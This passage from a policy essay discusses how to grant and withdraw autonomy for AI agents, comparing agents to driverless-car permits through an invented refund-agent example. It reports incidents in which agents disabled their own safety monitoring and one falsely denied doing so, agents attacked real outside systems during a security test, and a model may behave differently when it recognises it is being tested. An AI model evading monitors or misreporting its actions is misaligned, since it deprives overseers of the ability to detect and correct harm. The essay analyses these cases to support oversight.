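Both jobs are boring, though, and the safety driver in the Tempe crash was looking at a phone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent, accept 93% of its approval prompts and over time stop paying close attention. An approval is therefore weak evidence that anybody checked the action, although the high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the actions may have been fine. IMDA suggests monitoring how often approvers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond.

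Many users stop approving individual actions once they know the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, so they supervised it more as a safety driver would. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

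This is how people behave when nobody sets an entry condition. The study doesn't show whether users who turned approval off had good reason to. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some may have changed the setting only because they disliked it. People who distrusted the agent may also have quit long before their 750th session. The best evidence that users had good reason to turn approval off comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

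When Anthropic looked at agents that other companies had built on its models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. A permit system would aim for more human involvement on complex tasks than on simple ones.

Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action an agent takes, and should care more about whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The company sells agents, so it benefits from looser rules, but people who have to approve every action do tend to stop checking carefully. The argument is strongest for software, which people can test before they release it. Monitoring works less well for refunds that reach the customer within seconds, because there is little time to intervene.

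### Asking for help

A person who answers an agent's questions does much the same job as a remote assistant. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. This suggests that the agent has some sense of when it is unsure, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

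About 12% of the agent's stops were requests for missing passwords or other access. Someone who gives an agent a password widens its operating domain in the middle of a task, perhaps without realizing it. A remote assistant for Waymo, by contrast, can advise a car to go around a truck but can't add a freeway to its permit. Larkspur should therefore let the refund team answer questions about a customer's trip, but require a manager to grant any new access.

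Agents can also overwhelm the people who help them, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout. If a payment system fails and every copy of an agent asks for help at once, the queue of requests will grow just as quickly.

### Stopping halfway

A parked car is usually safe, but an agent that stops suddenly may leave a customer with a canceled booking and no replacement. Programmers can often group changes in one database so that either all or none take effect, but this is much harder when the steps involve different companies' systems. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) calls for records of what the agent did and for rollback mechanisms, which restore an earlier state.

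The company also has to decide when the agent should stop. Arora and colleagues recommend setting a maximum number of attempts, a deadline and a level of uncertainty at which the agent gives up control. They point out that "keep trying" is a decision about what the system should do, and that leaving out stop conditions often leads to runaway behavior. Their hospital agent stops if missing chart data stays unresolved for two hours. If it runs out of time, it passes the case to the clinician on call, with what it has found so far.

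An off-switch alone isn't enough, because it can stop the agent when stopping is unsafe. For each task, Larkspur would need to identify the points where the agent can safely stop and test that it can reach one. This is easy for a refund agent, which can safely stop at any time before it sends the payment.

### Levels and certificates

Several researchers have proposed levels of autonomy for agents. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted the SAE scale for cars, keeping its levels from 0 to 5. An agent at level 4 can do all its tasks alone in certain circumstances. They rate an agent separately on its effect on the world, the complexity of its goals and the breadth of its abilities.

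*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At the next three levels the user is, in turn, a collaborator who shares the work, a consultant who gives feedback, and an approver who signs off on important actions. At the top level the user is an observer, who can only watch the agent or switch it off.

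According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel base their scale on how the agent performs its tasks, while Feng and colleagues base theirs on what the user does. Feng and colleagues' scale is more useful for permissions because a company can choose the user's role. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, so a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) takes the same view and defines five levels of "allowed" autonomy. At the third level, people can still interrupt the agent and reverse its actions, but at the fourth they set goals and constraints and no longer supervise the steps.

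Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which come closest to a DMV permit. A developer would give an outside body (a government agency, nonprofit or company) a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument modeled on a safety case that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The outside body would run its own private tests and then certify the highest level at which the agent may operate.

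Each certificate would cover one set of specifications, such as the model, instructions and tools, in one environment. A change to any of these could invalidate it, although the developer could renew it faster after a minor update. This is stricter than California's rule for cars, which lets a company change its driving software without a new application. It could also be a heavy burden, since developers often change models and tools.

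The certificate would have a narrower purpose than a safety case. It would show Larkspur that an agent reliably asks before it acts, but not whether the refunds it proposes are correct. The test that Feng and colleagues suggest could also give a low autonomy level to an agent that never asks for help and often fails, even though it acts alone. This is because testers first run the agent alone, then add human help until it succeeds often enough, and the amount of help determines its level.

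*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes certifying an "operational envelope" that specifies an agent's autonomy, its permitted actions, its subject area and the safety conditions it must always meet. The certificate would tie the test evidence to one version of the agent.

These proposals mostly describe what an agent may do at each level and give less detail on when it should move up. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026), who work at Pheo, a company that develops such a system, give a rule for promotion. The agent moves up separately for each skill, and only if people correct its work less often than they did three review periods earlier, the correction rate is below a set limit, and a person authorizes the move. If a validated quality score is available, enough of the agent's recent work must also pass it. The agent moves down automatically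 if corrections rise too far. The pilot compared ways of producing good answers, so it didn't test whether the promotion rule leads to good decisions.

### An illustration: the refund agent

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, Larkspur receives about 100 refund requests a day. It first lets its agent handle only double charges and trips that ended early. The agent may read trip and payment records. It may refund no more than the fare, and only to the card used to pay.

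| Step | What the agent may do | Entry condition |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | It drafts a decision and a reply. A person makes the refund. | The agent decides at least 285 of 300 past requests correctly, including known frauds. |
| Acting with approval | It prepares the refund and sends it once a person approves. | Staff corrected fewer than 2% of the last 500 drafts, the rate has fallen, and a manager signs off. |
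| Acting alone under a small limit | It sends refunds of up to $20 without approval, to a total of $1,000 a day. Larger refunds still need approval. | Staff corrected fewer than 1% of the last 1,000 refunds of up to $20 and caught at least 19 of 20 planted errors. The payment system enforces both limits, and a manager signs off. |
| Acting alone under a higher limit | It sends refunds of up to $100 without approval, to a total of $3,000 a day. | Staff corrected fewer than 1% of the last 500 refunds between $20 and $100, and audits of the smaller refunds found no rise in errors. A manager signs off. |
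| New type of task, such as lost property | It only drafts. | The agent passes a test on past requests of that type, then goes through every later step. |

The planted errors are used to estimate what share of the agent's mistakes approvers miss. If staff notice only half of them, a correction rate of 1% means about 2% of the agent's refunds are wrong. Weber and Taneja recommend checks of this kind because a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped looking.

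The daily total matters as much as the limit on each refund. With only the $20 limit, a faulty agent could send 10,000 wrong refunds overnight and lose $200,000. The daily total would stop it after 50 refunds. Larkspur should build both limits into the payment system, because an agent can lose track of a written instruction, or an attacker can persuade it to ignore one. IMDA likewise recommends enforcing human approval through the system where possible.

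Evidence for the higher limit comes from refunds between $20 and $100, which staff have been approving. Thousands of correct $5 refunds would be a poor guide to refunds of that size, because larger sums attract more fraud. Waymo has been in a similar position in California since the DMV's restriction took effect on November 11, 2026. It may run driverless cars on city streets but needs a specialist at the wheel to test on freeways.

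A higher limit can also bring the agent into conflict with other systems. IMDA gives the example of a customer service agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Larkspur would need to test the two agents together before raising the limit, or the first may promise passengers refunds that the company then refuses to pay.

The company should also ask whether it needs an agent for every request. An ordinary program can detect a double charge by comparing two payments. Arora and colleagues say a company should justify using an agent instead of a simpler alternative like this, and decide in advance how much improvement would make the agent worthwhile.

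### Tasks have no map

A permit for a car can specify streets, speeds and hours because people can agree on where the car is and how fast it is going. A request like "sort out this passenger's complaint" has no comparable measures. Arora and colleagues consider agents most suitable for tasks whose steps nobody can set in advance, so it is hard to define limits for agents in the tasks where they are most useful.

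One reply is that nobody can list every driving situation either, a point *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) makes about testing. Unexpected situations can still arise inside an operating domain. Waymo's approved domain included every type of road, but its cars misread construction zones on freeways.

The reply is sound, but agents have more trouble recognizing the boundary than cars do. A car can check its location against a map. Larkspur's agent may receive a refund request that mentions, in the third paragraph, that the car hit the passenger's bicycle. The message is then also a damage claim, which is outside the agent's domain. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* expects an agent to notice such cases and then halt, refuse or pass them on. This relies on the same judgment that the boundary is supposed to limit. Larkspur could add a separate check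 on incoming messages and send unclear ones to staff, but that would give staff more work.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, agrees that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess them all. But Khlaaf proposes defining an operating domain and assessing each intended use separately. Aviation regulators similarly certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general.

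This works well when a company hires out an agent for a known job, though the list of jobs can get long. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* lists 52 possible uses in finance alone, with more expected. This approach works badly for a personal assistant that controls a whole computer, because such an agent can do almost anything its user could do with a keyboard and a browser.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings illustrate the trade-off. They gave a Waymo car 4 out of 5 for autonomy but only 2 for breadth, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model with access to tools, got 3 for both. Waymo's cars can work without a driver partly because driving is all they do. The objection therefore holds against a single permit for a general-purpose agent but is much weaker against a permit for refunds.

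### Limits on tools do not limit consequences

Even a clear boundary may not prevent harm. An agent with permission to send email can send a reminder, make a promise that binds the company or disclose a customer's private records. *AgenticOS* (2026) describes how an agent's powers can be broader than its task. A user asks an agent to organize a project's results and write a summary, but the computer gives it general powers to read files, use the network and start other programs. An attacker who takes control of the agent can combine these powers to steal data.

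Reversible actions can have permanent consequences. Dayos classifies password resets as fully reversible, and staff can reset a password again. But if the agent has given an impostor access to an account, a second reset won't erase what the impostor has read.

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample of nearly a million, or about 8,000, were irreversible. It had to classify each action separately, so it could not detect harm that came from a series of steps that each looked harmless.

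Like an agent, a driverless car can cause harm while staying within its permitted limits. For example, it can keep to approved streets at a legal speed and still block a fire engine. But an approved area and a speed limit restrict whom a car can hit and how hard, while a list of approved tools puts a much looser limit on the harm an agent can cause.

A company can respond by controlling combinations of tools. Arora and colleagues would forbid combinations that conflict, and require a person or a fixed program to check any later step that changes something before it runs. For example, Larkspur could let its agent read payment records and write to passengers, but have a program block any message containing a card number. The program would stop the leaks Larkspur had thought of, but probably not a clever new one.

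It can also limit the consequences directly. The $1,000 daily total caps what Larkspur can lose in wrong refunds, whatever the agent was trying to do. An hour's delay before each payment would give staff time to cancel it. These limits work well for money because Larkspur can count it and hold it back.

They work much less well for words and information. A daily limit cannot make it safe for the agent to tell a passenger that Larkspur accepts the blame for a crash. Larkspur could reasonably let the agent send standard replies without approval, but a person should probably keep approving all other messages long after Larkspur has stopped checking small refunds.

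## Judging the record of an AI agent and withdrawing its permission

Suppose Larkspur's refund agent has sent 1,000 refunds of up to $20 without approval, and staff who checked all of them afterward found no mistakes. By the 3/*n* rule, its true error rate is very unlikely to be above 0.3%. At that rate, 1,000 refunds would include three wrong ones, costing Larkspur at most $60 in total, so the record is good enough for small refunds.

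The agent's record is far too short to show that it won't send one passenger's information to another. To rule out a leak rate above one in 100,000 tasks, Larkspur would need 300,000 tasks without a leak, which would take more than eight years at 100 tasks a day. A developer whose agents handled a million similar tasks a day could complete that many in about seven hours, provided somebody checked them.

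An AI agent's record is harder to check than a driverless car's. A crash leaves a damaged car, but a passenger who gets $20 by mistake has little reason to report it. Larkspur therefore can't assume that a task went well just because nobody complained.

### What replaces the mile

A mile is the same length for every car, but an agent's work has no such natural unit. The main candidates all have weaknesses.

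| Unit | Where it works best | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Short, similar jobs such as refunds | A two-minute refund counts as much as a week of programming. |
| Action | Long jobs with many steps | An agent that takes more steps to do the same job can get a lower error rate. |
| Hour | Planning how many people must be on duty | A fast agent can make more mistakes per hour than a slow one but fewer per task. |
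| Value at stake | Payments and purchases | Nobody can put a reliable price on a leaked medical record. |
| Opportunity for a particular harm | Rare, serious faults | Somebody has to recognize and count the opportunities. |

Suppose the agent sends 990 refunds of $5 and 10 of $100, and gets one of the $100 refunds wrong. It has made a mistake in 0.1% of its tasks, but has misdirected 1.7% of the money and failed on a tenth of the large refunds. Larkspur should look at the failure rate on large refunds before it raises the agent's limit.

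The choice of unit can greatly change an incident rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization during security tests. The company found the first three by searching about 141,000 session transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of one incident per 47,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million.

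The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the larger search covered many other kinds of work. All four incidents happened in tests from one outside partner, in which a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet. The number of sessions with that fault would be a much better denominator than either total.

A regulator should therefore choose the unit before it sees the results, and ask for separate figures for each kind of task. Developers can probably supply them. OpenAI has a system that reviews the full record of each internal agent session and assigns a severity level within 30 minutes, according to AI News.

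### What replaces the human crash rate

For refunds, Larkspur could use the staff who previously decided them as the baseline. It could mix their old decisions with the agent's and have experienced reviewers judge a random sample without knowing who made each one. Complaints would be a poor substitute, because they miss unnoticed errors by both the staff and the agent.

The two sets of cases must also be comparable. Suppose the agent handles only double charges and trips that ended early, and decides 1% of them wrongly. Suppose also that staff wrongly decide 2% of all requests but only 0.5% of those two kinds. The agent's error rate is then twice that of staff on the same work, even though it is half their overall rate. Waymo's researchers made a similar correction when they matched human crash rates to the parts of each city where the robotaxis drove.

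A human baseline is much less useful for misconduct that people in the same job almost never commit. A refund clerk may type the wrong amount but is very unlikely to break into another company's computers to close a case. The human rate of such break-ins is so close to zero that no agent could realistically show a lower one, so a regulator would have to set its own limit.

Larkspur can also compare a new version of the agent with the previous one. That would show whether an update had made the agent worse, but not whether the earlier version was good enough.

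### Who would collect the incidents

On July 28, 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems during a routine security test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Agents under test had acted against real people and organizations outside the institute. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports such actions by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 in 9 of 43 test runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model was running without its usual security safeguards. AISI (2026) called the incident serious, although it caused no real-world harm.

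In another case, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behavior (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)).

In October, OpenAI reported two cases in which its own agents had weakened its internal monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One had been told not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat, and it took this as a reason to turn off alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitor so that a program would match a reference version, then falsely told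 the user it hadn't. OpenAI suggested the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but had no "satisfying explanation". It had also seen agents launch software with monitoring switched off in several other cases, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

The false denial means a company can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did. Larkspur needs logs that the agent can't edit, just as the DMV needed Cruise's full video.

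A public body would have to collect reports from Larkspur, the developer and the victims, because each has only part of the information. Larkspur knows which refunds were wrong but not whether the same model is failing at other companies. The developer can compare sessions across customers but may not know that a refund went to the wrong person. A victim may not realize that an agent was involved.

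*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out the choices such a body would face, including who must report and to whom, whether reporters can stay anonymous, how the body enforces reporting, and what it does with a report. The paper defines an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm. A definition that required actual harm would exclude AISI's July incident.

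LawAI, a legal research organization, argues that voluntary reports from AI companies haven't been enough, and calls for mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents. The wiki episode supports that view. But a count of incidents alone would have the same weakness as NHTSA's crash reports, which don't include mileage. Companies should also have to report how many sessions of each kind their agents ran.

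### Rare and very large harms

One car can kill the people in and around it, but an agent with access to a hospital's computers could harm many more, and a good record may show no sign of the danger. Suppose each task carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $50 million loss. The average loss is $50 per task, more than most refunds are worth, but at 100 tasks a day Larkspur would go 27 years on average before the loss happened.

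Larkspur doesn't have to estimate the chance of a disaster if it can make the disaster impossible. An agent with no access to the main customer database can't leak it, whatever its error rate. Companies can also count warning signs, which are more common than disasters. One such sign is an agent turning off a monitor, which may do no damage by itself but makes later harm harder to catch.

This reply works well for refunds but badly when an agent cannot do its job without the dangerous access, as with one that repairs a power company's control systems. In such cases, a person should keep approving important actions even after years without a serious mistake.

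### One fault in many copies

Unlike a thousand clerks, a thousand copies of an agent all run the same model and can make the same mistake on the same day. A large number of completed tasks can therefore be weaker evidence than it appears. A million tasks completed without error in one quiet month may not include the unusual request that every copy would mishandle.

Vehicle fleets share this difficulty, since a single Waymo software release caused the school-bus fault wherever its cars met the same situation. Agents can spread a fault further because banks, hospitals and robotaxi companies may all use the same model. Changing supplier might not help. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the problems they found were especially prominent in Mythos 5, but that models from other providers gave similar results.

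But a developer can also repair every copy at once, and a fault that affects many customers should show up sooner than one clerk's bad habit. Larkspur can give a new version 5% of its refunds for a week while the old version handles the rest, and it can cap total spending across all copies. These measures limit the damage from a shared fault, but only if the company introduces updates gradually and somebody compares incidents across customers.

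### Behavior during a test

An AI model may recognize that it is being tested and act differently, whereas there is no reason to expect a driving system to drive more carefully when a DMV official is watching.

In a test, a model that behaves well because it expects to be judged will look safer than it is, while one that behaves badly because it thinks nothing is real may look more dangerous than it would be in ordinary work. A model can also be wrong about what is real. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated AISI's July test in simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

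Newer models did better in the follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the models did better because of better training or because they recognized the test. A regulator deciding whether to give those models more freedom would need to know which explanation was right.

Granting permission in steps partly answers this problem, because it produces a record of real work. Larkspur's agent is already dealing with real passengers while it drafts refunds for staff to approve. It could still behave differently once approval ends, since it may be able to tell which stage it is in. Larkspur can make that harder by auditing a random sample of refunds afterward, without letting the agent know which ones staff will check.

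Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, which seems right. Good behavior in a test should count for less, because a model might recognize the test and behave well only for that reason.

### Wider tasks and new behavior

When a company widens an agent's domain, the agent may behave in ways it never did on the old tasks. In OpenAI's first October case, an instruction not to send messages was harmless during a chat search but became a reason to silence security alerts when the same agent moved on to a repair. Testing the search and the repair separately might not have revealed the problem.

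Laboratory tests have the same limit. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post for OpenAI, Sheahan (2026) argues that some failures appear only when models meet the full range of real use. AISI's own results also show how much the setting matters. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) reported in April that they had found no confirmed sabotage in four models tested as coding assistants. The July incident doesn't contradict that result, because it involved another model and a different kind of task, but someone who had relied on the April result would not have expected it.

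Besides starting each new type of task at the drafting step, Larkspur should add one tool at a time and rerun the old tests each time, because a new tool can change how the agent does its old work. If the agent gains access to drivers' phone numbers for lost-property requests, for example, Larkspur should check that the agent doesn't start giving them to passengers who want refunds.

The earlier record can still show that the agent follows Larkspur's refund rules and that the logs work, so the company doesn't need to repeat everything. But a general-purpose assistant may get a new kind of task every hour, and returning it to drafting each time would leave its user doing most of the checking.

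### EU powers over AI models

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) notes that these models can power many services, including AI agents. The Commission says agents have no legal category of their own, but the rules for AI models and systems apply to them. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also help decide whether it falls under the stricter rules for models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm.

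*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing strength. The office can demand documents from a developer. If those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, with outside experts and access to the source code. The Commission can then request changes, restrict sales of the model or have the model withdrawn. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

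People who work with model providers can also report violations to the AI Office through a secure whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a model can report its developer to the office. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

The AI Office first made real use of these powers after the summer's security incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests in October (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

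The Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the AI Office can act on them. But people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. California doesn't have this gap for cars, because the DMV treats testing on public roads as the first stage that needs a permit.

The office may also lack the people to do the work. Christoph cites a report that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise these models by 2030.

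### US measures since June 2026

A June 2 executive order set up a voluntary framework for the most advanced models and stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not have imposed licensing without authority from Congress.

On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described this as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, but the controls removed both models from public access until July 1. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the government had cleared a broad launch.

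Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The government had not published the framework when he wrote in October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Conner had made the same argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that is strongly critical of the administration. In that earlier piece, he accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to secret rules that a president could use to reward friends and punish enemies. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and review by the courts.

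| | California's driverless permits | EU powers over AI models | US measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval before release** | The DMV must approve each stage. | None | Officially voluntary, but OpenAI waited for the government before launching GPT-5.6 broadly. |
| **Published evidence requirements** | Minimum miles, a safety case and an incident record | Documentation and, for models with systemic risk, risk assessment | None |
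| **What the rules cover** | One company's vehicles in a defined operating domain | A model and its risks across many uses | The release of a model and who may use it |
| **Ways to narrow permission** | Limits on area, hours, roads, weather and fleet size | Risk-reduction measures, restricted sale, withdrawal or recall | Export controls and requests to limit a release |

Neither the EU nor the United States lets an agent gain autonomy by meeting published conditions. In the EU, a developer can release a more autonomous agent without first asking the AI Office, which must then find any problems itself. That is closer to Arizona's approach than to California's, although the AI Office can demand far more information than Arizona can. In the United States, a developer may have to wait for the government without knowing what evidence will be enough. Axios' *AI+ Government* described American policy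 in June as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

California's test of "unreasonable risk" is also vague, so officials would still have discretion under a permit for agents. But Larkspur would have a list of what to submit, and outsiders would have something to compare the decision with.

### Restricting one kind of activity

In November the DMV took Waymo's driverless cars off freeways but still allowed them on city streets. A similar order for agents might let them keep writing software for their own company but require a person's approval before they submit changes to anyone else's project.

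Larkspur could impose that limit on its own agent within minutes, and the developer could impose it for many customers at once. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI paused an internal deployment to build new safeguards, so a developer can withdraw permission from its own agents before a regulator acts. OpenAI's monitoring of outside developers' agents can stop some sessions automatically, but it only sends alerts for others and doesn't cover every type of connection.

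The European Commission probably has the best legal basis for a narrow order. Under *Article 93*, it can request measures to reduce a systemic risk after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If the developer first offers a suitable commitment, the Commission can make it binding. Either route could take much longer than the six days between the Burlingame incidents and the DMV's restriction. The article doesn't expressly require an evaluation before the Commission restricts or withdraws a whole model, so that broader measure might be faster in an emergency, though it would also stop a great deal of harmless work.

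No US agency has a comparable general power over a single activity of AI agents. Export controls fit poorly because they govern who can get a model, while the problem may be one task that everyone's agents do badly. Industry regulators may be better placed. A bank regulator, for instance, could tell the banks it supervises to stop letting agents approve loans, without affecting agents that write software.

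Enforcement would be harder than for driverless cars, which anyone can see on a freeway, because an agent's email or software change may look just like a person's. As with Larkspur's refund limits, the most reliable place for a block is the service the agent has to use, such as a payment system or a software site. The agent must also be unable to change the block or the logs inspectors use to check it.

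An order to the developer would do little about a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are already public. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Payment systems and software sites could still require human approval, but someone running a private copy could try to pass the agent off as a person.
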